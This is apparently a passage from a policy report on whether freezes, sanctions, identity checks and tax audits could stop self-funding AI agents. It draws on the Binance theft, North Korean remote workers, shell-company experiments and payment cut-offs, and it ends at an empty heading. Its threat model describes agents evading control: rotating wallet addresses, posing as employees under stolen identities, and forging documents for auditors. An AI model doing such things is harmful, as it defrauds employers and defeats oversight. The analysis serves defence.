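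The assets the hackers kept have been harder to stop. By 7 November they had turned about $175 million of the stolen assets into bitcoin, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026). Two weeks later, Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reported that $149 million in bitcoin had gone into transactions that combine many people's coins to hide who owns which, while $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the theft. Elliptic found that the launderers also traded through tokens they had created themselves, so that no payment led directly from a stolen wallet to a clean one (quoted in Greig, *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*, 2026).

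Much of this movement was automated. Elliptic traced 12,000 wallets and more than 40,000 transactions in the first few days but found no evidence that AI agents had made the decisions, according to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026).

### Slower freezes and smaller targets

Binance knew at once that it had lost the money, and it could call on the issuers and the US Secret Service. When there is no such victim, a freeze can take much longer. In June 2023 Israel published a seizure notice for wallets linked to Tawfiq al-Law, a money changer whom the United States later accused of helping Hezbollah. A report by Democratic staff in the US Senate found that 34 of 39 addresses were not frozen until March 2024, the month OFAC listed him. More than $34.6 million left the wallets in the meantime (EconoTimes, *Senate Democratic Staff Cite More Than $34.6 Million in USDT Outflows*, 2026). Tether's chief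 executive has defended the company's broader record.

A delay like that would make a freeze almost useless against an agent with small savings. An agent that takes in $100 a day in stablecoins and keeps $500 at its address would receive $27,000 over nine months, and a freeze at the end would catch less than 2 per cent of it. The freeze would also stop later payments to that address, but only until the agent gave its customers a new one.

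Issuers have also concentrated on much larger sums. In February 2026 Tether said it had frozen about $4.2 billion in total. The compliance company AMLBot counted $3.3 billion frozen by Tether at 7,268 addresses from 2023 to 2025, or about $450,000 per address. It found that Circle froze only $109 million at 372 addresses over the same period, partly because Circle usually waits for a legal order. Circle's record is more relevant to AI agents because nearly all x402 payments are in its coin. On the day of the Binance theft, Circle froze more than seven times as much as it had in those three years. It can evidently act quickly in an emergency, but it is unlikely to treat an agent sending phishing messages as an emergency.

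### Ransomware payments

OFAC has tried to make victims less willing to pay ransomware gangs. In 2020 and 2021 it warned that a victim who paid a listed gang could be breaking the law even without knowing who the gang was. One listed Russian group, Evil Corp, then kept changing the name of its ransomware. The security company Mandiant concluded that Evil Corp was probably trying to hide its identity from victims who would have refused to pay a listed gang. The listing therefore seems to have cost the group money, though it did not stop it from operating.

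Chainalysis estimates that ransomware payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to $892 million in 2024 and $820 million in 2025. Payments fell in 2025 even though the number of victims that gangs claimed on their websites rose by about 50 per cent that year.

Several explanations fit these numbers. Police disrupted LockBit, then the leading gang, in February 2024, and payments to it fell by about 79 per cent in the second half of that year. More companies could restore their files from backups. Victims had also learned that paying might not help. In 2024 the American payments processor Change Healthcare paid $22 million, but another gang then turned out to have the stolen data. The gangs may also have attacked smaller companies or exaggerated their lists of victims. According to Coveware, which negotiates for victims, the share of its clients that paid fell from 85 per cent in early 2019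 to 23 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. That decline began before OFAC's warnings, so sanctions cannot be the whole explanation.

The fall in payments in 2025 may not be real. Chainalysis first estimated 2024 payments at $814 million, then raised the figure as it identified more of the gangs' wallets. If it raises the 2025 figure by the same proportion, the total will be about $899 million, slightly more than the revised figure for 2024.

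This is a general problem with blockchain estimates. Suppose gangs receive $1 billion a year, and a tracing company finds 80 per cent of it one year but 70 per cent the next because the gangs have got better at hiding it. The company would report a fall of an eighth, although the gangs received the same amount. The companies that make these estimates also sell tracing to banks and police, and outsiders usually cannot check which wallets they have attributed to whom. An American appeals court found tracing evidence reliable enough to uphold the conviction of the man behind Bitcoin Fog, another mixing service (Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*). But linking a man to a single service is much easier than estimating the total that all gangs receive.

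An agent that extorted money would face the same resistance from its victims as a gang does, but customers would have no reason to stop paying an agent that sold useful summaries, even if it spent the proceeds on harm.

### Deterrence and incapacitation

Sanctions can work by deterrence, which makes people afraid to act, or by incapacitation, which leaves them unable to. The Tornado Cash listing worked by deterrence. The contracts ran as well as before, but users, exchanges and some builders had reason to fear penalties and kept away. In the Binance freezes, North Korea was incapacitated because it cannot spend coins that Tether and Circle refuse to move, though fear of punishment did not stop it from stealing.

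Deterrence can work on a developer who runs an agent for profit, because that person has a legal identity, a bank account and something to lose. It cannot work if the developer is dead, and it is unlikely to work on a government that sponsors an agent. The agent might obey the law if it was trained well enough, but the threat of prison would not deter it.

Freezing an agent's money doesn't depend on deterrence, but someone must find the right address while it still holds money, and do so again each time the agent moves to a new one. An agent can also prepare for a freeze by paying for server time in advance, as the programs in Dogariu and Pouwelse's simulation did. This could give it weeks to earn more.

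Governments may still be able to act against an ownerless agent by deterring the firms that supply it. A hosting company has licences, staff and assets that a government can threaten. If the company learns that a listed address is paying for a server, it has good reason to close the server at once, even if the agent has paid for weeks in advance. But if the agent pays from a new address that nobody has connected to it, the company will take it for an ordinary customer.

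## North Korean remote workers: a precedent for hidden earners

A company can obey a sanctions list only if it recognises the people on it. Employers have often failed to recognise North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under other people's names and send most of their pay home. Much of the work is ordinary programming, and the main harm comes later, when their government spends the money on nuclear weapons and missiles. These workers are the closest human precedent for an AI agent that does lawful work under a false identity and spends its earnings on something harmful.

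### How the wages reach North Korea

The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which the United States issued with ten allied governments, describes the scheme. A worker, often one of a small team in China or Russia, first buys or steals a real person's identity or makes one up from a mix of real and invented details. If an employer hires the worker and sends a laptop, the laptop goes to a paid helper in the country where the worker claims to live. The helper keeps it running so the worker can use it from abroad. Investigators call a home with many such machines a laptop farm.

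The employer pays wages through its ordinary payroll, often into a helper's account. The helper keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Launderers then move the money through banks, payment services or cryptocurrency to the North Korean agency that runs the team.

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of 11 governments, published the fullest account of the workers' earnings in *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). According to the report, managers expect at least $10,000 a month from each worker, and workers may keep as little as 5 to 10 per cent of what they earn.

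In 2017 the UN Security Council ordered member states to send home almost all North Koreans earning income in their territory by December 2019. North Korea's remote work scheme has continued despite this order, which is about as broad a ban on income as governments can impose.

### Worker numbers and income

MSMT estimates that the IT workers earned $350 million to $800 million in 2024. It counts 1,000 to 2,000 of them abroad and another 450 to 1,200 in North Korea, and calls these numbers conservative. In 2023 a UN panel estimated that 3,000 to 10,000 were abroad. Some workers have since gone home and kept working from there, but much of the difference may be because the workers are hard to count.

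The estimates of workers and income are hard to reconcile. If 3,200 people, MSMT's highest count, each earned its average of $10,000 a month, they would make $384 million a year. To reach $800 million, each would have to earn almost $21,000 a month. A few earn far more than that, but either there are more workers than MSMT counts or their total income is nearer the bottom of the estimated range.

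Other published figures vary even more widely. Fortune (2025) puts the income at up to $600 million a year, while SecurityWeek's *US Storms 29 Laptop Farms* gives $88 million over six years, which may include only the money investigators had traced. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) gives a newer estimate of $450 million to $800 million for 2025, but this covers all North Korean labourers abroad, including factory workers, so it cannot show whether the IT workers' income rose or fell.

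### Prosecutions, raids and sanctions

American prosecutors have mostly caught the workers' helpers. The best-known is Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm in her Arizona home from 2020 to 2023. She hosted more than 90 laptops and sent 49 other devices abroad, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Woman Gets Eight Years for Part in $17m North Korean Scheme*. The workers used 68 stolen identities, and Chapman processed their pay through her own accounts. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

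| Case | Employers | Pay earned | Known payments to helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman, 2020–2023 | 311 | Over $17 million | $176,850 (1%) |
| Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang and four others, 2021–2024 | Over 100 | Over $5 million | $696,000 (14%) |
| Three men who pleaded guilty in Georgia, 2019–2022 | Not given separately | $1.28 million | $59,347 (5%) |
| Erick Prince, 2020–2024 | Over 64 | $943,069 | $89,000 (9%) |
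| Two Americans charged in October 2026 | Over 70 | About $3 million | Not given |

The figures for the Wangs come from the Justice Department's June 2025 announcement, and those for Prince and the Georgia group come from its November 2025 announcement. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) describes the latest case, which rests on allegations that no court has yet tested.

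By June 2025, investigators had searched 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states and seized about 200 computers. In September 2026, they searched more than 40 homes in Texas and took 187 devices (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*).

The authorities have recovered little of the wages. Chapman forfeited $284,000 that she was due to pass to the workers, less than 2 per cent of what they had earned. In the Wang case, investigators seized 29 financial accounts that together held only tens of thousands of dollars. Employers had no reason to withhold wages from people they believed to be honest employees, and the helpers soon passed the money on.

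Investigators did better against Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold stolen identities to workers. He agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million, including $570,000 investigators had already seized from him and his associates. In June 2025 the Justice Department also asked a court for $7.74 million tied to an illegal employment scheme.

On 28 October 2026 the Treasury sanctioned two Russians accused of laundering about $3.5 million each for a North Korean company, according to Greig (2026), in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*. Argentina froze assets linked to a woman suspected of laundering workers' earnings, and Pakistan opened a case against an alleged forger (Greig (2026), in *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report*).

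### AI tools and hired people

The workers use AI to invent faces and convincing work histories, and to write applications. The October sanctions included a North Korean company that, according to the Treasury, had helped workers use AI to get hired in the United States. Clumsy machine translation used to be a warning sign, but according to the FBI alert, language models can now write convincing profiles and messages in a second language.

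However, the workers have also come to need more help from people. In an advisory quoted by Greig, the FBI reports that they pay Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews, give fingerprints and take drug tests. They also increasingly hire freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria to do the job itself for a fraction of the salary. Physical checks have pushed the workers towards hiring more people, because AI can supply a face and a fluent application but not fingerprints or a urine sample.

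### What exposed the workers

Employers' checks often failed. Chapman's workers got jobs at 309 American companies, including some of the largest, but tried and failed to get work at two government agencies, according to WYSU (2025). Government jobs usually involve stricter vetting, which may explain the difference. Many of the private-sector jobs seem to have been short, since the workers earned about $55,000 per employer on average in posts that often paid more than $100,000 a year.

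Freelance platforms and payment firms can notice signs that a single employer cannot. An employer sees one applicant with one identity document, but a platform may see the same document on five accounts, or five accounts sharing an internet connection. A payment firm can see that a payment account is not in the name of the person who did the work. MSMT reports that Western payment platforms have closed workers' accounts, which delayed or blocked their wages, and that many workers probably responded by moving towards cryptocurrency.

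The security company CrowdStrike, which helped with the 2026 investigation, found workers using the same disguised device in several jobs. But the FBI warns that no single sign identifies these workers, because many of their habits look like normal remote work. It also warns that crude filters would turn away qualified applicants.

Tax records contain clues too. Otto reports an allegation that the group charged in October filed false employment records with the tax and social security agencies in the names of more than 25 victims. A victim who checked those records would find wages from an employer they didn't recognise. Such records seem to have helped more as evidence afterwards than as an early warning, since several schemes in the table ran for three years or longer.

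Investigators rarely publish what first led them to a worker, so these controls are hard to rank. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) similarly argues that MSMT's many examples of money laundering do not show which intermediaries the workers could easily replace, or where a disruption would do the most damage.

### Whether income fell

There is no good evidence that the income has fallen much. MSMT found "a modest decrease" from 2023 to 2024, but its estimate for 2024 is too wide for a modest change to mean much, and most of the raids came later. In August 2026 the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) still put the income at $800 million a year, but that figure matches the top of MSMT's range for 2024, so it may not be a new measurement.

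Money was still arriving after the 2025 raids. The security company DTEX traced $1.97 million that passed through one sanctioned North Korean defence company between December 2025 and February 2026, according to SC Media's *North Korea’s IT worker scheme funds Russia’s war effort, report finds* (2026). CrowdStrike expected the Texas raids to have a limited effect, mostly in the area where they took place.

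Enforcement may still have reduced what North Korea keeps. Suppose a job pays $10,000 a month, a helper takes 14 per cent, as in the Wang case, and a freelancer does the work for $3,000 (an invented figure). North Korea then keeps $5,600, though the employer pays as much as before. The North Korean worker has time for more jobs, however, which could make up for the loss.

Some workers turned to extortion when they lost their jobs. The security company Mandiant told MSMT that since late October 2024, recently dismissed workers had more often threatened to publish their former employers' data or give it to competitors. Before then, dismissed workers had sometimes tried to get rehired by recommending another of their own false identities. They may have abandoned that tactic because they suspected that employers had discovered who they were. The turn to extortion is fairly direct evidence for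 the displacement in the break-even model, where losing lawful income makes crime more attractive. An employer that finds an AI agent posing as an employee should therefore revoke its access to data before stopping its pay.

### How an AI agent would differ

| | North Korean worker | AI agent in a remote job |
|---|---|---|
| Human name | Needed for payroll and most payment accounts | Also needed, but not for sales through x402 |
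| Simultaneous jobs | Limited by working hours, unless others do the work | Limited mainly by computing costs and available identities |
| Cost of a lost account | Unpaid wages, another identity and another job search | The same, but applying for new jobs costs much less |
| Paid helpers | Needed for laptops and checks in person | Needed for the same tasks, but not for work that is entirely online |

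The largest difference between these workers and AI agents is the number of jobs they could hold. MSMT describes one worker who used at least 12 identities while looking for jobs in Europe and the United States. A person with 12 full-time jobs would soon miss meetings, but an operator could run a separate copy of an agent for each job. Losing one job would not interrupt the others. Each copy would still need an identity that no other applicant at the same company was using.

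Long working hours could also expose an agent. The joint alert tells platforms to look for accounts that stay logged in unusually long or report implausibly high working hours. These checks would flag an agent that worked day and night, but they would also flag an honest freelancer who openly used one.

Checks that tie agents to responsible people would do little here, because the employer doesn't know it is dealing with an agent. The identity documents may be genuine and belong to someone who has never heard of the job.

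### Helpers as the target

Helpers have a fixed address and something to lose, so they are easier to find and deter than a worker in China or a piece of software. One helper can also support many jobs. MSMT considers workers based in North Korea more vulnerable to disruption than those abroad because they depend more on foreign helpers to find work and move money.

But stopping the whole scheme would take many arrests. Chapman's workers earned about $5.7 million a year. At that rate, North Korea would need 61 helpers like her to earn $350 million a year and 140 to earn $800 million, and most of the other helpers in the table supported much smaller operations. New helpers also seem easy to recruit. One of the men in Georgia received only about $3,450 for lending his identity, hosting laptops and helping workers get past employers' checks. The FBI says the workers look for people under financial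 stress, who may not understand the risk or feel able to refuse the money.

Raising the price of help could do more against a self-funding agent than against North Korea. The agent in the earlier model earns $100 a day and has $40 left after costs. If a helper takes 14 per cent of its revenue, $26 remains. If helpers feared prison and demanded three times as much, the agent would lose $2 a day. North Korea can afford higher fees more easily because it can leave its workers with almost nothing.

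Helpers can also cheat whoever they work for. A helper who receives wages in their own account can keep them, and neither North Korea nor an agent could safely sue. According to the FBI, North Koreans have hired people to intimidate laptop farm operators at their homes. An agent whose own operator had died would have to find its own way to make a helper pay, and the helper might feel safer keeping the money after learning that no one was left to complain.

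## Experiments on identity checks and income audits

An agent or operator that cannot trust a helper to hold its money might use a company instead. Unlike software, a company can open a bank account because it is a legal person. Corporate service providers set up companies online for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. International rules require these providers to identify the beneficial owner, the living person who controls the company. If a provider skips this check, the customer gets an anonymous shell company, one that does no business of its own and that investigators cannot trace to anyone.

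### Emails to company sellers

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers, including would-be money launderers and corrupt officials, to test whether providers follow the rule. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes the test, which ran in 2010 and 2011, and compares it with a repeat ten years later.

In the first round, the researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,146 emails to 3,773 providers, approaching each provider twice, at least three months apart. Every email gave common business reasons for wanting a company and asked the price and which identity documents the provider needed. The researchers randomly varied the customer's nationality and some of the wording to test whether riskier customers got different answers.

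| Provider's response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for authenticated identity documents | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for documents without authentication | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Offered a company with no identity check | 8.7% | 10% |

Of the providers that replied in the first round, 22 per cent asked for no identification, compared with about a quarter in the second. The two rounds used different lists of providers, so the small rise may not reflect a real change, but a decade of stricter rules brought no visible improvement.

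Providers in offshore tax havens were less likely to offer anonymous companies than those in rich countries. In the first round, a customer would have had to email more than 25 offshore providers, on average, to get one anonymous company, compared with about ten in the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. American providers seldom replied, but of the 660 that replied, 274 asked for no identification.

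In *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman report that mentioning international law to providers had no significant effect on compliance. Mentioning penalties did not improve it either. Offering to pay extra made providers less likely to follow the rules. Signs that the customer might be corrupt led fewer providers to reply, but also lowered compliance.

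An AI agent could exploit these odds more easily than a person because it can write to hundreds of providers at almost no cost. If one email in ten produces an offer and the replies are independent, 22 emails give a 90 per cent chance of at least one offer. This calculation may overstate how easy it is to buy the service, since the experiment recorded only what providers wrote, and some might have asked for documents before completing a sale.

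Public registers of company owners did not reliably identify who owned a company. Britain's register relied on what owners declared about themselves, as registers of AI agents do today, and it accepted an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. Britain began requiring identity checks in November 2025. By contrast, in March 2025 the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners.

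### Emails to banks

A shell company still needs a bank account to receive card income. In a later experiment, the same three researchers legally set up 12 companies around the world and emailed about 5,000 banks to request accounts. They varied the companies' apparent risk through the country of incorporation and the wording of the emails, and stated annual revenues of $500,000, $3 million or $30 million.

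The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) summarises the early results. Signs of terrorist financing made banks significantly less likely to reply and more likely to refuse. Companies from two well-known tax havens, the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles, got almost as many replies as others, but banks followed the identification rules less often when dealing with them. In about a third of the replies that asked for documents, banks did not specify that these had to identify the beneficial owner, so an employee's passport might have been enough. Banks did not treat companies with higher revenue differently.

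*Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), a draft, called banks "remarkably insensitive to risk". The final version, *Banking Bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2025), found that banks responded moderately to risk, though the effects were small. The draft attributes the insensitivity to the standard scripts that large banks give junior staff, which leave little room for judging each customer. If so, telling banks to watch for dangerous agents would probably achieve little, and a fixed rule, such as opening no account until someone has verified the owner, would better suit how banks work.

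### The Danish audit experiment

Identity checks take place before an account earns anything, and revenue audits come afterwards. The best evidence on how people respond to audits comes from Denmark.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and deliberately left the other half alone. Random selection made the results informative about taxpayers in general, whereas ordinary audits concentrate on suspicious returns. The following year, the authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. Some letters said an audit was certain, and others said half of the recipients would be audited.

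Evasion depended heavily on who reported the income. Employers and banks report wages and interest to the Danish tax authority, and people evaded tax on well under 1 per cent of such income. The rate was around 40 per cent for income that only the taxpayer reported. Total evasion was modest because third parties reported most income.

A simple model of a dishonest taxpayer explains the difference. Let p be the chance that the authority discovers hidden income, and f the fine as a multiple of the unpaid tax. For each dollar of tax evaded, the expected gain is:

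(1 − p) − p × f

Suppose the fine equals the unpaid tax, so f is 1. If the chance of discovery is 5 per cent, someone who hides $100 of tax gains $90 on average. If an employer has already reported the income and a computer checks the tax return against that report, the chance might be 95 per cent, and hiding the same amount loses $90 on average. With this fine, evasion has an expected profit only if the chance of discovery is below 50 per cent.

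The letters and the earlier audits fit this model. Both led people to declare more of the income that only they reported, but had no effect on how much they declared of the income that third parties had already reported, where there was little to correct.

The experiment did not assign types of income at random, and wages differ from a small trader's earnings in other ways. The auditors would have missed some income that left no trace, so the true evasion rate on self-reported income was probably higher. The letters matter for an agent only if a living operator reads them and fears a fine.

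### American figures by type of reporting

The United States shows the same pattern on a larger scale. The tax gap is the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimated it at $696 billion in *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) and expected to collect $90 billion of that eventually. The table covers one part of the gap, the income tax that individuals underreported.

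| Type of income | Share misreported, 2014–16 | Tax gap, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Wages, which employers report and withhold tax from | 1% | $9 billion |
| Interest, dividends, pensions and similar, mostly without withholding | 6% | $22 billion |
| Sole traders' profits, rents and other income with little or no reporting | 55% | $179 billion |

The 55 per cent figure includes profits, which sole traders can understate by exaggerating expenses as well as by hiding sales, so it does not mean that they hide more than half their sales.

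These are still the latest figures. The IRS has delayed the update due in autumn 2025 (Johnson, *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*), and it had not appeared by 17 November 2026 (EconoTimes, *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*). The projections assume that people behave as they did in 2014 to 2016. The IRS also warns that it lacks data on digital assets and illegal activities, the two kinds of income that matter most for harmful agents. The Government Accountability Office's *Tax Fraud* (2026) separately estimates annual losses from tax fraud at between $116 billion and $304 billion, a wide range that shows how little anyone knows about hidden income.

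### Suspicious-activity reports and recovered money

Banks also have to look for crime in their customers' payments. In the United States, a bank must generally file a suspicious-activity report when it suspects that transactions totalling $5,000 or more involve crime. FinCEN received about 4.6 million such reports from financial firms in the 2023 fiscal year.

Most reports of suspicious transactions lead to no known investigation. Europol, the European Union's police agency, found in 2017 that authorities investigated only about a tenth of those filed in Europe. Critics conclude that banks file too many, mainly to protect themselves from fines. Defenders reply that investigators use them. In a 2020 study of six American law enforcement agencies, the Government Accountability Office estimated that 72 per cent of their investigators had used reports filed under the bank secrecy rules. Both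 findings can be true, because a report that starts no investigation may still help an investigator who already has a suspect's name.

Governments seem to do even worse at recovering criminal money. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze less than 1 per cent of laundered money worldwide, and probably about 0.2 per cent. Europol estimated that EU countries confiscated 1.1 per cent of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014.

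Nobody knows the total proceeds of crime, however, so any recovery rate depends on an estimate. If a government confiscates $1 billion, the rate is 1 per cent if proceeds are estimated at $100 billion and 2 per cent if they are estimated at $50 billion. Recovery rates also leave out crimes that people decided not to commit because the money would be hard to use. The share recovered varies widely between cases, from less than 2 per cent of the wages in Christina Chapman's laptop farm case to about half of what victims paid in the 3ve advertising fraud.

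In 2019 David Lewis, then executive secretary of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international anti-money-laundering standards, said that the preventive measures expected of banks had a "100% failure rate", according to Findley, Gullo and colleagues. He was describing how well banks assess risk, so the figure does not measure how much crime there would be without the rules.

A small agent would rarely reach a bank's $5,000 reporting threshold. An average iLands agent spends 23 cents a day on computing, so it would take almost 60 years to spend that much. Larger agents could reach the threshold within weeks, but sellers of computing do not have to file such reports.

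### Who would face an audit, and which records exist

Software files no tax return, so an audit of an agent is an audit of the operator or company behind it. A tax authority could carry one out, and so could a platform whose contract lets it ask sellers for their accounts. The authority has more records, but in the United States they cover income much better than spending:

| Record | Who holds it | Does the IRS receive it routinely? |
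|---|---|---|
| Card sales | Acquiring bank or payment processor | Yes |
| Sales through an online marketplace | The marketplace | Only if a seller has over $20,000 and over 200 sales in a year |
| Cryptocurrency sold at an exchange | The exchange | Yes, from 2025, with exceptions for small stablecoin sales |
| x402 income in a self-custodied wallet | The public blockchain, without a name | No |
| Purchases of computing and model use | Server host or model provider | No |

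The developer's $20 subscriptions are therefore like the Danish wages, because a third party reports the sales. The one-cent lookups are more like the American sole trader's takings, because the buyers are scattered programs and there is no reason for any of them to report a one-cent purchase.

Sellers of computing would be the most useful new group to report to the tax authority, because a self-funding agent may have thousands of customers but only a few suppliers. The authority can already demand a seller's records on a particular customer, but it has to know whom to ask about. Routine reports would remove that requirement, but they would also send the government the spending of every lawful AI business. The reports would have to name the customer, because a report that an unknown wallet bought $9,000 of server time would not show whose tax return to check.

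### A $6,000 gap

Suppose a company runs an agent that earns $3,000 a month. The company declares this income, and the platform's report confirms it. The agent's computing bill, however, is $9,000 a month. An auditor can work out how much money has no known source:

Gap = spending + additions to savings − declared income − documented money from elsewhere

If the company adds nothing to its savings and documents no other money, the gap is $6,000 a month. Many innocent explanations are possible. Young companies often spend more than they earn, using an investor's money or a loan. Cloud companies give new customers free credit, so the company may have paid less than the $9,000 of use shown on its bill. It may also have paid three months' costs at once, or it may use the same account for an unrelated product.

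In this invented example, records from the cloud company and the bank explain most of the gap:

| Item | Monthly amount |
|---|---|
| Computing bill | $9,000 |
| Declared income, confirmed by the platform | −$3,000 |
| Free credit from the cloud company | −$2,500 |
| Transfers from the owner's savings | −$2,000 |
| Still unexplained | $1,500 |

The last $1,500 might come from undeclared x402 sales, a secret sponsor or fraud, and the auditor cannot tell which from the calculation alone. They would have to look at what the agent does, perhaps through the records of its host or model provider.

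The tax return alone may not reveal the gap. If the company claims the whole computing bill as an expense, it shows a loss of $6,000 a month, which invites questions. But if the agent secretly earns the other $6,000, the company can leave out both that income and $6,000 of the computing bill. The return then shows $3,000 of income, $3,000 of costs and no profit. The true accounts would also show no profit, with $9,000 on each side, so the company has evaded no income tax. A tax authority therefore has little financial reason to investigate a self-funding agent that only breaks even, however much harm the agent does.

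Other harmful agents would leave no gap between declared income and computing bills. Marino and Juels's hypothetical trading agent could declare $9,000 in profits and spend it all on computing for cyberattacks. An agent running on stolen computing has no bill in its operator's name.

### Split accounts and too many records

The calculation works only if the auditor can attribute all the income and spending to the same operator. An operator might spread sales over several marketplaces, keeping each below the reporting threshold, or divide the computing bill between hosts. If the accounts share a taxpayer number, the authority can still add up whatever the firms report. It could not do so if the operator used a separate anonymous company for each account, so the usefulness of income audits depends partly on the identity checks that many company providers skipped.

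The number of payments is less of an obstacle than it seems, because software can total them almost at once. If the missing $6,000 came from one-cent lookups, there would be 600,000 payments a month. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 1,670 hours to go through them, close to a year of full-time work.

Too many suspicious cases would be harder to handle. Suppose 100,000 operators report their computing bills, and 1 per cent of them hide substantial income. Suppose also that a program looking for large gaps between those bills and declared income catches 80 per cent of the operators hiding income and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the honest ones. It would flag 10,700 cases, of which only 800, or 7.5 per cent, would involve hidden income. At four hours per case, the reviews would take 24 full-time staff about a year. The share of honest operators with large gaps could well be higher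 than 10 per cent, because many AI businesses lose money.

Automatic requests for an explanation would reduce the auditor's work. If they cleared four in five of the honest operators, 2,780 cases would remain, and 29 per cent of those would involve hidden income. But an agent can also answer these requests, using a language model to write a convincing loan agreement or investor's letter. The auditor would do better to ask the bank whether the loan arrived and the cloud company whether it gave the credit.

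## Case histories of payment cut-offs and their cost to lawful users

Payment firms have often cut off a named target first and explained later, if at all, whereas an auditor can ask for an explanation before taking any money. In four well-known cases, these cut-offs also hurt people who had broken no law.

### WikiLeaks

In late November 2010 WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, began releasing about 250,000 cables from American embassies. Within ten days Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Western Union and Bank of America had stopped processing donations to it. Silicon UK reports that the card networks cited suspected illegal activity. No court had convicted WikiLeaks or ordered anyone to stop paying it, so the firms were relying on their own terms of service.

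WikiLeaks claimed that the blockade had destroyed 95 per cent of its revenue. This roughly agrees with the figures in Finextra's *WikiLeaks ceases publishing to fight 'financial blockade' as funds dwindle*, which show monthly revenue falling from about €100,000 in 2010 to €6,000 in 2011. WikiLeaks' estimate of its total loss, up to €50 million, is much harder to believe. A loss of €94,000 a month adds up to about €1 million by October 2011. According to Reuters (2011), WikiLeaks received $135,000 in the 24 hours before card donations stopped. Even if it had kept receiving that much every day until October, the total would have been about €31 million, and donations would surely have fallen as news coverage of the cables declined.

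WikiLeaks funded itself from its reserves for most of a year. In July 2011 DataCell, an Icelandic hosting company, briefly reopened card donations, until Valitor, the local partner of Visa and Mastercard, refused to process them. That October WikiLeaks suspended publishing to focus on raising money. It said it needed $3.5 million for the next year, about 30 times what it was then receiving.

In April 2013, Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Valitor to process WikiLeaks payments. It called Valitor's refusal "baseless" and gave the company 15 days to honour its contract with DataCell or pay 800,000 kronur ($6,800) a day (American Banker, *Iceland's Top Court Orders Valitor to Process WikiLeaks Payments*). WikiLeaks and DataCell then sued for 9 billion kronur (WL Central, *WikiLeaks and DataCell sue Visa/Valitor for 9 billion ISK*, 2013). In 2019 a Reykjavik court awarded them 1.2 billion kronur,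 about $10 million, and Valitor planned to appeal, according to the blog Cyberianz (2019).

WikiLeaks had also begun accepting Bitcoin in June 2011. Bitcoin did not replace the lost donations at the time, since WikiLeaks still reported a 95 per cent loss four months later. But the coins it kept rose in value, and in 2017 its founder, Julian Assange, thanked the US government for a return of more than 50,000 per cent. An AI agent with a server bill due next month could not wait six years for such a gain.

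### Backpage

Backpage was an American classified advertising website. It carried ordinary listings but was best known for its adult section, where many advertisements were for prostitution and some were for trafficked children. Thomas Dart, the sheriff of the county that includes Chicago, wanted to close it. According to Courthouse News, Backpage had already won several lawsuits over sex advertisements on free speech grounds.

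On 29 June 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, wrote to Visa and Mastercard, calling on them to "cease and desist" from letting their cards be used to pay for advertisements on Backpage. He had no legal power to order this, but both companies complied. WILMap's case summary, *Backpage.com, LLC v Thomas J. Dart, Sheriff of Cook County*, notes that they refused payments for every kind of advertisement on the site, including those unrelated to sex. To keep its customers, Backpage stopped charging for basic advertisements, which left it with little income.

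Backpage sued Sheriff Dart. The trial judge, John Tharp, refused an injunction because he accepted that the card companies had left to protect their brands. An appeal court overruled him on 30 November, finding that Dart had used his office to threaten the companies, violating the constitutional right to free speech. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that the companies must have known for years what Backpage sold, so only the threat could explain their sudden departure. The law blog Credit Slips disputed this in *How Backpage Is Different from Choke Point* (2015), arguing that card networks never deal directly with merchants. If that is right, Visa and Mastercard may have learned something new from the letter as well as being threatened by it.

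The ruling stopped the sheriff but did not require the card companies to return, and they stayed away. Backpage survived without them for almost three years. Prosecutors later alleged that it had disguised payments through shell companies and taken cryptocurrency. In April 2018 federal agents seized the website and shut it down, and its chief executive pleaded guilty. The Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that similar sites had moved abroad, where American investigators had more trouble getting evidence.

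### Gambling payments

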